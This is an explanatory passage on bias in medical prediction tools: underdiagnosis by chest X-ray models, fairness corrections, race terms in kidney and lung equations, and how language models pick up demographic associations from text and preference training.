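Chest X-ray models usually learn from radiologists' reports, which are less reliable labels than the known answers to mathematics questions that tutoring software can learn from. If a radiologist overlooked a disease, it is labelled as absent. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, found that models trained this way were more likely to call a sick patient healthy if the patient was female, Black, Hispanic, young or insured through Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. This is evidence of unequal errors, but it is much less clear whether the models copied the errors from the labels, added errors of their own, or responded to real differences in how common illness was in each group.

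### Who the models missed

The researchers used three public collections of X-rays.

| Collection | Where the X-rays came from | Images |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | A Boston hospital, 2011–2016 | 371,858 |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, 2002–2017 | 223,648 |
| ChestX-ray14 | The research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health, 1992–2015 | 112,120 |

Researchers trained a neural network on each of three chest X-ray collections and another on all three together, using only the images as input. The labels came from software that searched the radiology reports for a list of conditions. An X-ray counted as "no finding" if the software found none of them.

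The researchers counted a diagnosis as missed when a patient had at least one recorded condition but the model labelled them "no finding". They focused on this error because hospitals may use such models to decide whom a doctor sees first. A patient given the wrong disease label would still see a doctor, but a sick patient labelled healthy could wait much longer.

Only the Boston collection had data on race and insurance. There, the models missed diagnoses more often in women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and Medicaid patients than in others. The rate was usually higher still for patients in two of these groups. Hispanic women had a higher missed-diagnosis rate than white women, and the highest rates were among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid.

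In the Stanford data, the models also missed diagnoses most often in women and younger patients, but in ChestX-ray14 they missed them most often in men and patients over 80. The hospital that supplied the ChestX-ray14 images admits only people with illnesses its researchers are studying, and the test set contained just 37 "no finding" images from patients over 80, so the reversal may not mean much.

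*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) reports the size of these gaps in newer models. On Stanford X-rays, the models' missed-diagnosis rate was 14 to 17 percentage points higher for patients under 40 than for the largest age group, and about 10 points higher for Black patients than for white patients.

Part of the pattern reverses when the measure is the share of patients labelled "no finding" who are actually ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that this share was lower for women and younger people than for men and older people. Fewer young people are ill, so a "no finding" label is more often right for them, even though young people who are ill are more likely than ill older people to get one by mistake. This is an example of the conflict that Chouldechova's formula describes.

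### Could the data explain the pattern?

In the Stanford data, 21% of X-rays of Black women under 40 had no finding, compared with 9% for Black women over 40. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argue in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that differences like this can make missed diagnoses more common in some groups than in others when a model uses one cut-off for everyone.

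Differences in base rates alone can create gaps in missed-diagnosis rates. Suppose that in every group, a model gives a "no finding" label to half of the healthy patients, and half of its "no finding" labels are correct. Of 1,000 Black women under 40, 210 are healthy. The model correctly labels 105 of them, so it also gives the label to 105 of the 790 who are ill, a missed-diagnosis rate of 13%. Of 1,000 Black women over 40, it gives the label to 45 healthy women and 45 of the 910 who are ill, a rate of 5%. For white women under 40, 15% of whom are healthy, the rate is 9%.

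Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that their models weren't just noisy, because the groups with more missed diagnoses had fewer false alarms. That is a fair argument against noise, but different base rates of disease could produce the same pattern. A group with more healthy people tends to get higher "no finding" scores overall, so a single cut-off produces more missed diagnoses and fewer false alarms in that group.

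The other objection concerns the labels. The researchers split each collection at random into training and test images, so any bias in the doctors' diagnoses was in both sets. Bernhardt and colleagues point out that this could make an unfair model look fair or a fair model look unfair.

Suppose two groups each have 100 sick patients, 50 with obvious signs of disease and 50 with faint ones. Doctors diagnose everyone in group A but miss 30 of the faint cases in group B, so the records for B list 70 patients as sick and 30 as healthy. Three models would get these results for group B.

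| What the model does | Missed, according to the records | False alarms, according to the records | Actually missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every sick patient | 0 of 70 | 30 | 0 of 100 |
| Repeats each of the doctors' mistakes | 0 of 70 | 0 | 30 of 100 |
| Labels every faint case in B healthy | 20 of 70 | 0 | 50 of 100 |

When the models are scored against the records, the perfect model looks worse than the one that copies the doctors. If the network can recognise the group but can't tell which faint cases the doctors caught, the last model is the most likely result of training, because 30 of the 50 faint cases are labelled "healthy". That model raises the share of B's sick patients labelled healthy from 30% to 50%, which is amplification in the strict sense.

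Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues describe their result as a form of bias amplification. They found more missed diagnoses and fewer false alarms, which is consistent with the last model, but also with different base rates and no bias in the labels. Separating the two explanations would require checking the diagnoses independently. The software that assigned the labels also made errors. On a sample of Stanford X-rays, its "no finding" label had an F1 score of 0.76 against radiologists' own labels, where 1 would be perfect.

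The original researchers accepted several of these points in a published reply, including those about base rates, biased training data and the labelling software, according to Lee (2022), in *Diagnosis*. They maintained that the datasets contain biases that developers must address before hospitals use the models. Their paper had argued that equal missed-diagnosis rates are desirable even when disease is less common in one group, because a missed diagnosis harms a sick patient whatever its statistical cause.

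The remedy still depends on the cause. Developers can correct for different base rates by reweighting the data or changing the cut-offs, but biased labels may require doctors to diagnose the images again. Separate cut-offs also become impractical when groups overlap. The Boston data has two sexes, five age bands, six racial categories and three types of insurance, so covering every combination would take 180 cut-offs, many based on very few patients.

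### Recognising race and relying on it

The last model in the table has to identify which patients are in group B, and a neural network can often do this from the image. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, studied how well networks recognise patients' self-reported race. *Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection* summarises the findings from an earlier version of the work. The networks recognised race in several types of scan and on outside data. Differences in age or tissue density did not explain the result. The networks could still recognise race in images so degraded that experts could not tell they were medical images. The information came from every region of the image, so cropping out one part would not remove it.

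According to the review *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* (2026), radiologists can't see race in these images, and no one has explained how the networks detect it. They may not be able to do so in every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that heart ultrasound models could predict age and sex at other hospitals, but predicted race less accurately and less consistently. Those models seemed to infer race from other characteristics that happened to differ between racial groups in the data.

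A model that can infer race doesn't necessarily use it to diagnose disease. The internal features of one of Askari and Golnari's models identified patients' sex almost perfectly, yet its missed-diagnosis rates for men and women were nearly the same. The danger is that a model will use group membership as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without a clinical basis. It would then give a patient with faint signs of disease a lower score for belonging to a group with fewer recorded cases. In toy experiments by Hall and colleagues, bias amplification was strongest when the group was easier to recognise than the class.

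### Corrections that worked in one hospital

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays to look for signs of such shortcuts. The models predicted "no finding", an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs or a collapsed lung. The researchers froze each model's internal features and tested how well a second, simple model could use them to predict a patient's age, race or sex.

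Rates of missed diagnoses differed by as much as 30 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. Models whose features revealed more about a patient's age, race or sex tended to have larger gaps between groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age in the "no finding" task, 0.71 for race in detecting fluid, and 0.59 for sex in detecting a collapsed lung.

The researchers then compared ordinary empirical risk minimisation with several corrections:

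- *Resampling* balances the groups in the training data.
- *GroupDRO* gives extra weight to whichever group the model currently serves worst.
- *DANN* trains a second network to guess the patient's group from the model's features, and adjusts the features until the guesses fail.

Some of these methods worked well on patients from the same hospital as the training data. A model trained the ordinary way missed an enlarged heart 20 percentage points more often in one age group than in the other. GroupDRO and DANN produced models that closed this gap and had a similar AUC, the chance that a model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Resampling helped only in some cases.

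Models with smaller gaps in missed diagnoses did worse on other measures. In the "no finding" task, they had larger gaps in calibration, and the correlation between the two gaps was −0.85 across age groups and −0.64 across racial groups. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem predicts this kind of conflict.

The correlation between revealing a patient's group and making unequal errors does not prove causation. Askari and Golnari tested this more directly by deleting information about age, race and sex from the features of two existing models, then training small networks on what remained. The method removes only what a linear model could use, so a more flexible model could still identify sex.

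| Gap in missed diagnoses | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40, compared with the largest age group | BiomedCLIP | 16.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Under 40, compared with the largest age group | RAD-DINO | 13.6 | 10.1 |
| Black patients, compared with white patients | BiomedCLIP | 9.5 | 4.4 |
| Black patients, compared with white patients | RAD-DINO | 10.6 | 9.6 |

The deletion lowered AUC by only 0.01 to 0.02. The test is good evidence that the models relied on age, although the researchers deleted all three characteristics together and ran it only three times. The evidence on race is weak because the larger of the two reductions could be due to chance.

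### What happened at other hospitals

Yang and colleagues next tested their Boston models on five other collections of chest X-rays, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere, but fairness carried over much less reliably. In five of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic, the models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, smaller gaps in Boston were only weakly associated with smaller gaps elsewhere.

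A model can become unfair in a new hospital because the move affects one group more than another. One model trained at Stanford had almost no gap between men and women there. On the Boston X-rays, its missed-diagnosis rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. A developer who had checked it only at Stanford would have had no reason to expect this gap.

A developer often has to choose a model before seeing any data from the hospital that will use it. Yang and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing. Picking the model with the smallest gap in Boston did worse than picking the one whose features revealed least about patients' groups. DANN, which removes this information, was the best training method on the same test. These results are averages over 42 combinations of dataset, diagnosis and patient characteristic, so a hospital would still need to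 test the model on its own patients.

Hospitals may get little help from the manufacturer. When Yang and colleagues published their study, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not require developers to test models on outside data. *Fairboard* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 691 FDA-cleared devices that found 95.5% had no demographic information about the patients used to evaluate them.

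### Levelling down

Closing the gap in missed diagnoses between two groups does not always help the group with more of them. Suppose 100 older and 100 younger patients have the same faint signs of an enlarged heart, and 60 of the older patients and 30 of the younger ones have the condition. A model that relies on age gives each older patient a risk of 60% and each younger patient a risk of 30%. With a cut-off of 50%, it flags every older patient and no younger ones. If a developer removes the information about age, the model gives everyone a risk of 45%, so it flags no one.

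| | Missed, older | Missed, younger | Gap | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age used, cut-off 50% | 0 of 60 | 30 of 30 | 100 points | 40 |
| Age removed, cut-off 50% | 60 of 60 | 30 of 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Age removed, cut-off 40% | 0 of 60 | 0 of 30 | 0 | 110 |

The correction in the second row levels down. It closes the gap by missing all the older patients with the condition, and does nothing for the younger ones. Lowering the cut-off, as in the third row, finds everyone with the condition but creates 110 false alarms. A training method that counts every mistake equally would rank the second row, with 90 mistakes, above the third, with 110, even though a missed heart condition may be far worse than an unnecessary scan.

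Yang and colleagues warn that enforcing equal error rates often causes levelling down, but they do not count how often it happened in their own models. Other comparisons give only partial evidence. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) compared six approaches on ChestX-ray14 and found no significant difference in how much accuracy varied between groups (p = 0.32). But the approaches differed clearly in accuracy for the worst-served group, and one that altered the images to hide patients' characteristics ranked last. A hospital using that approach would have had worse predictions for the worst-served group without a measurable gain in equality.

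A method can also greatly reduce the gap between groups while predicting very poorly. *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a method that cut differences in accuracy between groups by 69%, but its overall accuracy was 53.15%. Diagnosing glaucoma by coin toss would leave almost no gap, since it would be about 50% accurate in every group.

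### Models that combine images and text

Many newer systems learn from images and text together, and some can identify diseases without specially labelled training images. They have similar problems. *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) tested such models on five collections of chest X-rays. Compared with qualified radiologists, the models consistently missed more diagnoses in marginalised groups, especially among Black women. In the Boston data, the rates of missed diagnoses for women aged 18–40 and women over 80 differed by around 20 percentage points.

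The comparison with radiologists is useful because different base rates could affect human readers too. If the models' gaps are wider than the radiologists' on the same X-rays, base rates probably do not fully explain the models' gaps. But the comparison does not test for amplification in the strict sense.

These systems can also read a patient's race or sex in the accompanying text, so they don't need to infer it from the image. *Hearsay* (2026) examined what they do when the image is missing, which can happen when a hospital's software fails to retrieve a scan. The models gave diagnoses anyway, and these varied with the patient's demographic description. The differences ran in the same direction as the disparities earlier studies had found in chest X-ray models.

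Demographic details seem to matter less when the model has evidence about the case. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* gave three general-purpose models the same 286 cases while changing the patient's stated race and sex. GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 80.5% and 82.3% with text alone, and between 48.3% and 51.4% with text and images. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy varied more, by up to 4.7 points. These models are now out of date, and accuracy could still differ for particular diseases even when it is similar overall.

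### Newer ways to narrow the gaps

Some recent studies report methods that narrow gaps between groups and improve predictions at the same time. In *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance*, Rehman, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models with computer-generated X-rays and found that disparities between groups shrank and the models gave more weight to the diseased parts of the image. This suggests that levelling down is avoidable when new training data helps a model learn the disease itself.

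How impressive such results are depends on the fairness measure. *FairMed-VLM* raised average accuracy from 73.1% to 78.3% across six sets of medical images and cut the demographic parity gap from 14.2% to 6.2%. But even a perfect model can violate demographic parity, so a smaller gap isn't always an improvement. In a German study of pneumonia X-rays, fairness training reduced differences between men and women on one measure but widened another gap, according to AuntMinnieEurope.

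Rare diseases remain especially hard for these models to detect. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* that changing how a model's scores were turned into decisions reduced the share of rare findings it missed from 86.6% to 74.1%. The change also lowered the miss rate for the worst-served groups by sex, age, race and insurance.

The strongest recent claim is that a method called CMAC-MMD narrows gaps in missed diagnoses without reducing overall accuracy, as Yesil Science's *New Algorithm Cuts Missed Diagnosis Gaps* reported in August 2026. The original paper, Zhang, Dunn and colleagues' *Intersectional Fairness in Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Disease Classification* (2025), observed that models were often less confident about patients in certain combinations of groups, such as older women of one race. The method trains the model to be similarly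 confident across these combinations, and does not need patients' demographic details once the model is in use.

The paper's figures match the news report, but they come from images of skin and eyes, not chest X-rays. For skin lesions, the gap between groups in the share of cases detected fell from 50 to 26 percentage points, and AUC rose from 0.94 to 0.97. For glaucoma, the gap fell from 41 to 31 points, and AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.72.

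These results support the claim about overall accuracy, but they don't rule out some levelling down. If the best-served group's detection rate fell from 95% to 85% and the worst-served group's rose from 45% to 59%, the gap would also shrink from 50 points to 26, but the model would miss three times as many cases in the best-served group. Overall AUC could still rise, because it measures how well the model ranks patients and does not depend on the cut-off. Detection rates for each group, before and after training, would show whether levelling down occurred.

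The skin result also comes from HAM10000, the collection Zhang and colleagues used to develop the model. They tested it again on 12,000 images from a separate collection, BCN20000, and the gap in that test is a better guide to what a new clinic could expect.

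## Race terms in kidney and lung equations

For decades, the equations that doctors use to estimate kidney and lung function explicitly included race among a handful of inputs, whereas chest X-ray models can infer a patient's race from an image without being given it. These equations are small models fitted to data from past patients. Their labels are physical measurements instead of people's decisions, so the records are more trustworthy than most in the earlier cases. Doctors have still disagreed about whether removing race makes care fairer.

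### The race multiplier in kidney tests

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the amount of blood the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. To measure it, a clinic has to infuse a chemical and track how fast the kidneys clear it. Doctors usually use an estimated GFR (eGFR) instead, calculated from the level of creatinine, a waste product, in an ordinary blood sample.

Two equations dominated American practice. Researchers fitted the older one, MDRD, to 1,628 patients, of whom 187 were Black. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* reports that study staff assigned each patient's ethnicity without explicit criteria, probably by looking at skin colour. The 2009 CKD-EPI equation came from data on 8,254 people, about a third of them Black. Earlier studies had found that Black participants had more creatinine on average than others with the same measured GFR, so a model that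 minimises average error gives them a higher estimate. *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI* reports that the race term raised eGFR by 21.2% in MDRD and 15.9% in CKD-EPI.

For a man with a creatinine level above 0.9 mg/dl, the 2009 equation is

eGFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.159 (if Black)

Without the race term, a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.6 has an eGFR of 141 × 4^−1.209 × 0.9929^50, or 18.5. If the laboratory records him as Black, his eGFR is 21.4. American patients who are not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their eGFR falls to 20, so the same blood test result qualifies a white man but not a Black man. The Black man's eGFR reaches 20 when the figure without the race term falls to 17.3. If that figure drops by two points a year, he starts building up waiting time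 about 1.4 years later than a white man with identical blood tests.

That delay doesn't prove that the equation was inaccurate, because its estimates were unbiased for both groups in the data used to fit it and reflected a real difference between them. But dividing patients into Black and non-Black leaves out the variation within each group, and a man with one Black parent could get an estimate of 18.5 or 21.4 depending on which group he was recorded in.

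### What the new equation gained and lost

In July 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force on the question. Over ten months it considered 26 approaches and narrowed them to five, according to the American Society of Nephrology (2021). It weighed accuracy against practical matters, such as whether laboratories could run the test, and considered the consequences for care, according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*.

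The task force chose a version of the CKD-EPI equation that researchers had refitted without race. *A Unifying Approach for GFR Estimation* (Delgado, Baweja and colleagues, 2022) gives the task force's reasons: the equation leaves out race, was developed with data from a diverse set of patients, was immediately available to every laboratory, and had possible harms that would not fall disproportionately on any one group.

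The main evidence came from *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021), which tested several equations on 4,050 new patients whose GFR had been measured directly. The table shows the median error, with a plus sign where the estimate was too high.

| Equation | Black patients | Other patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | +3.7 | +0.5 | 3.2 |
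| 2009, race term deleted | −7.1 | +0.5 | 7.6 |
| 2021, refitted without race | −3.6 | +3.9 | 7.6 |
| 2021, with cystatin C added, without race | −0.1 | +2.9 | 3.0 |

All four equations make unequal errors. Deleting the race term, as some hospitals had already done, put the resulting error entirely on Black patients. Refitting the equation split that error between the groups but left the difference between them as large as before. When Inker and colleagues varied the share of Black patients in the fitting data from 0% to 100%, the error in each group changed but the difference did not. As with the single slope for two schools, a shared model can only be a compromise between the groups. For the 50-year-old man, the 2021 equation gives 19.7 whatever his race, which is between the two old figures and below the threshold of 20.

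Accuracy for individual patients barely changed. The share of Black patients whom the equation placed in the correct stage of kidney disease fell from 63% to 62%, and the share of other patients fell from 69% to 67%.

The task force's claim about harms is true of the size of the errors, which are nearly equal, but not of their direction. An estimate that is too low can get a Black patient treated and placed in the transplant queue earlier. It can also lead to a false diagnosis, or rule out a drug because it is unsafe for people with weak kidneys. Estimates that are too high expose other patients to the opposite risks. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, argues for keeping the old equation because it gave Black and non-Black patients the same treatment recommendations at the same measured GFR. He cites a projection that 5.51 million non-Black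 adults would lose their diagnosis of kidney disease under the new equation.

Williams is right about calibration, because under the new equation Black and white patients with the same eGFR do not, on average, have the same kidney function. His argument is weaker for transplants, because the threshold of 20 is meant to find people who will soon need a kidney, and GFR alone predicts that imperfectly. Some research suggests that kidney disease progresses faster in Black patients, according to UCSF's *For Black patients, nixing ‘race adjustment’ may improve kidney transplant odds*. If two patients are both at 20, but one loses two points a year and the other loses four, the second is closer to kidney failure. An earlier study described there found that listing Black patients at slightly higher kidney function might make access to transplants more equal.

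A second blood test, for cystatin C, would make much of this argument unnecessary. The kidneys also filter this protein, and its level depends much less on race at a given GFR. An equation that used cystatin C alone was almost unbiased in both groups, and equations that combined it with creatinine were the most accurate. The task force's second recommendation was to use cystatin C more widely. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* describes a separate study by Hsu and colleagues that also found larger errors when race was left out of creatinine equations, but no such problem with cystatin C.

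### Giving back the waiting time

Changing the eGFR equation does not restore waiting time that transplant candidates have already lost. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the American transplant system, banned race-based eGFR formulas in July 2022. From 5 January 2023 it also required hospitals to look for Black candidates whose eGFR had been above 20 with the race term but would have been 20 or below without it. The hospital submits the old test result, and OPTN backdates the start of the candidate's waiting time to the date of that test (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024, *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*).

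By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had gained waiting time, with a median gain of 1.7 years and a total of 51,061 years, according to HealthDay's (2026) summary of a March 2026 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. A kidney transplant usually takes three to five years to come through (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), so the median gain was about a third to a half of the usual wait.

Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues compared transplant rates before and after the policy among 181,314 candidates. The rate for Black candidates jumped by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings, while the rate for everyone else rose by 0.6, which could be chance. Both rates then declined gradually at the same pace, so Black candidates seem to have kept their relative gain. A before-and-after comparison can't exclude other causes, but anything that affected all candidates in early 2023 would have shown up in both groups. Lyden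 and colleagues had seen the same divergence in the national registry by March 2024. They found no sign that deaths on the waiting list had changed differently for Black candidates.

The remedy depends on old laboratory results, which many patients don't have. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that 274 Black patients at one transplant centre were eligible, but only 109 got waiting time back. Another 104 lacked the necessary records, and nine had died. Patients who got no time back were more likely to have blood tests only from after they had started dialysis. Patients who saw a kidney specialist late may have lost the most time and have few records to prove it. Boston Medical Center, where some of the researchers work, says transplant centres have applied the policy unevenly.

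Outside the transplant system, the new equation may have changed much less. Stanford's hospitals and clinics adopted it in December 2021. A study of more than 547,000 of their patients found no change in referrals or visits to kidney specialists, for Black patients or anyone else, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Removing Race Adjustment in Chronic Kidney Disease Care*. The researchers point out that doctors do not base decisions on eGFR alone, and think that income, insurance and access to care matter more.

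The two results are compatible. The transplant network applies a written cut-off of 20, so a drop from 21.4 to 19.7 automatically changes what happens to a patient. A doctor deciding on a referral has no fixed cut-off and may treat the two numbers alike. The Stanford study also covered only one health system and less than two years after the switch, so later effects on kidney failure remain possible.

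### Lung function

In a lung test, the patient blows into a spirometer, which measures how much air they can force out in one second (FEV1) and in a whole breath (FVC). The laboratory compares the result with the normal value for a healthy non-smoker of the same age, sex and height. Older methods lowered that normal value by 12% for Black patients and 6% for Asian patients, according to *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis*. A 2012 set of equations dropped the fixed percentages but still used separate norms for each racial group. The race-neutral equations that replaced them in 2022 use roughly a weighted average of the groups' norms.

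A lower norm makes the same lungs look healthier. Suppose a Black veteran has an FEV1 of 2.75 litres, the race-specific norm is 3.5 and the race-neutral norm is 4.0. His result is 79% of the race-specific norm but 69% of the race-neutral one. The American standard for firefighters can disqualify anyone below 70%, so switching to the race-neutral norm could keep him out of a job. The switch would also raise his military disability rating from 10% to 30%, which is worth about $4,110 more a year.

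In a 2024 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Diao, He and colleagues estimated the national effects of the change, mainly using data from a large American health survey.

| Outcome under race-neutral equations | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Low lung volume without blocked airways | 2.34 million more | 5.37 million fewer |
| Moderate or severe COPD, a chronic lung disease | 428,000 more | 1.10 million fewer |
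| Disqualified from firefighting | 754,000 more | 1.27 million fewer |
| Yearly disability payments to veterans | $1.10 billion more | $0.52 billion less |

The firefighting figures cover working-age adults exposed to dust or fumes at work, most of whom will never apply to a fire department. The Department of Veterans Affairs has questioned the payment estimates, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator*. The number of new diagnoses also depends on who takes the test. Among the Black and white people studied in *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, the number of Black people with restricted lungs rose by nearly 40%. This is far less than the 141% increase that Diao and colleagues projected nationally for a broader category.

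Despite these shifts, the old and new equations were almost equally good at predicting breathlessness, hospital stays and death, with the AUC changing by about 0.01 at most. Changing the norm mostly moves the cut-off for each group and leaves people ranked in nearly the same order. For Black people, the new equations caught more of those who went on to have problems and raised more false alarms. For white and Hispanic people, they caught fewer and raised fewer false alarms.

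Nobody yet knows how many of the new findings in Black patients are real disease. The race-specific norms reproduced a difference in lung volume among people researchers had classed as healthy. If some of those people had undetected lung damage, the norm for their group was too low, and the equations missed the same damage in later patients. X-ray labels cause the same problem when they mark missed cases as healthy.

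More diagnoses also don't always benefit patients. Diao and colleagues cite a study in which surgeons who saw race-neutral results were less likely to recommend lung cancer surgery for Black patients. This might deny some patients a cure and spare others an operation their lungs could not have withstood.

### When a race term helps

The race term in the kidney equation made Black patients look healthier, but in other models it makes them look more at risk, and removing it can lead to them receiving less care. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) show this for colorectal cancer in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, using data from 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States.

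Doctors treat a family history of the disease as a warning sign, but some people don't know theirs. Black participants were less likely than white participants to report a family history (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely to say they didn't know (7.2% against 4.4%), although cancer was slightly more common among them. A reported family history raised the odds of cancer within ten years by 74% for white participants but made no measurable difference for Black participants.

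The model without race associated family history with the same 26% increase for everyone. It also lowered predicted risk equally for Black and white participants with no known family history, and so underestimated the risk for Black participants. Zink and colleagues added race and let the weight on family history differ by race. In the new model, Black participants with no known family history had 38% higher odds of cancer than similar white participants. The share of Black participants in the half with the highest predicted risk rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. If such a model were used to choose who gets screened, more Black patients would be offered a test that can save their lives.

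The gain was mainly in calibration. The model's ability to rank patients hardly improved, with the AUC for Black participants rising from 0.608 to 0.611.

The study is good evidence that family history predicts cancer differently in the two groups, but weaker evidence that missing records are the main reason. Suppose that family history raises the risk by 74% in everyone, that 10% of people have one, and that records miss half of these histories among Black patients. The few patients with an unrecorded history would barely raise the average risk of the "no history" group, so a recorded history would still go with a 67% higher risk. Something else must have contributed to the missing effect, such as wrong entries or differences in screening. Zink and colleagues checked several alternatives and acknowledge that other factors may play a part. A developer can use the race term without knowing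 the reason, but a hospital that takes better family histories might not remove the difference between the groups.

Removing a race term is likely to help a group if the term makes its members look healthier than they are. A biased label can give a race term this effect. If the hospital score that used spending as a measure of illness had included race, it could have ranked Black patients even lower, because they cost less than equally ill white patients. Removal also does little harm when a better measurement, such as cystatin C, can replace the race term.

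Removing the race term is likely to harm a group if the outcome is well recorded, the group's risk is higher than its other details suggest, and a high score brings something useful. Colorectal screening meets all three conditions. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* describes the same concern about models that predict whether a cancer will return. Lung function is harder to classify, because a low result can bring a veteran more money but end a firefighter's career. A hospital therefore has to check the errors in each group, with and without the race term, for each decision that depends on a score.

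### The federal rule and the state of practice

Section 1557 of the US Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applied the ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include printed equations as well as neural networks. Since 1 May 2025, the rule has required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or certain other characteristics as inputs, and to reduce each tool's risk of discrimination. The rule does not forbid race as an input, so a hospital could defend using a screening model like the one Zink and colleagues built.

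The duty to search starts from a tool's inputs, so a search for race terms would have missed the hospital risk score that predicted spending, which did not use race. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to that score. The rule's future is uncertain. Runquist describes federal requirements as narrowing in November 2026, and offers criteria that health systems can use themselves to decide when to keep race or ancestry in a model. A hospital that adopts them has a reason to keep checking even if the government stops requiring it.

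Many institutions have acted without waiting for regulators. Twelve health systems around Philadelphia agreed to drop race from four clinical tools, according to AONL's *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms*. It reports that 721 of their patients have moved onto or up the kidney transplant list since the systems changed their kidney equation. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations called for the 2021 equation to replace the Cockcroft-Gault formula in setting drug doses. The Cockcroft-Gault formula dates from the 1970s and is based on data from 249 people. It has no race term either, so the case for replacing it depends on accuracy.

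KFF's review *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of specialties and hospitals are abandoning tools that take race into account. A race-free kidney equation has been available since 2021, but McGovern's *From Equation to Equity* (2026) reports that health systems have adopted it unevenly. Until they all use it, a patient whose eGFR is close to a threshold can be placed above it at one hospital and below it at another.

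## Language models that advise clinicians and teachers

A laboratory can take race out of a kidney equation by deleting one term. But general language models, the kind behind chatbots, store what they have learned about race, sex and income across billions of numbers, and nobody knows which ones to delete. Researchers therefore test these models by changing a patient's or student's stated group, leaving the rest of the case alone and seeing whether the advice changes. In several of these tests, models recommended more urgent care for Black patients than for otherwise identical white patients, which is the opposite of what a history of undertreatment would suggest.

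### Learning from text

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large collection of text. This is empirical risk minimisation with the next word as the label, so if most descriptions of heart failure patients are of men, the model lowers its error by assigning "he" a higher probability than "she". Generating an answer can widen this gap, because a model that always picks the most likely word turns a 60% association into a 100% one, as the cut-off did for the advanced class.

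In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, OpenAI's GPT-4 generated 1,000 fictional heart failure patients, of whom 901 were men, compared with about half of real patients. GPT-4 over-represented men in 14 of 15 heart and circulatory conditions, and the later GPT-4o did so in 11. The medical text that GPT-4 learned from may also describe mostly men, so this is not necessarily amplification in the strict sense.

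*Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Plečko, 2026) compared ten open-weight models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, with American surveys of marijuana use, diabetes and income. Plečko gave each model some of a real respondent's details, such as race, sex and age, and asked for a story that mentioned the rest. A second model extracted those remaining details from the story. Plečko then split each gap between groups into the parts that came directly from group membership, through factors such as education, and through background differences such as age.

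The models amplified 15–44% of the effects that put a group at a disadvantage, dampened 30–59% and reversed 7–44%, depending on the model. These percentages don't measure how much the gaps grew. Any increase counted as amplification, so a model that copied the surveys perfectly would have "amplified" about half the effects through sampling error alone.

Some of the reversals are harder to dismiss. In the survey, Black and Hispanic people were 3.8 percentage points less likely to smoke marijuana monthly than white people of the same age, sex, education and income, but in stories by Gemma 3 27B they were 4.3 points more likely.

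### Learning from people's preferences

Developers usually go on to train the model on people's preferences. Annotators see two answers and pick the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score r, so that the chance of an annotator preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Further training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The annotators' choices show which answer they preferred but not why, so the reward model can learn to reward anything that the preferred answers happen to have in common.

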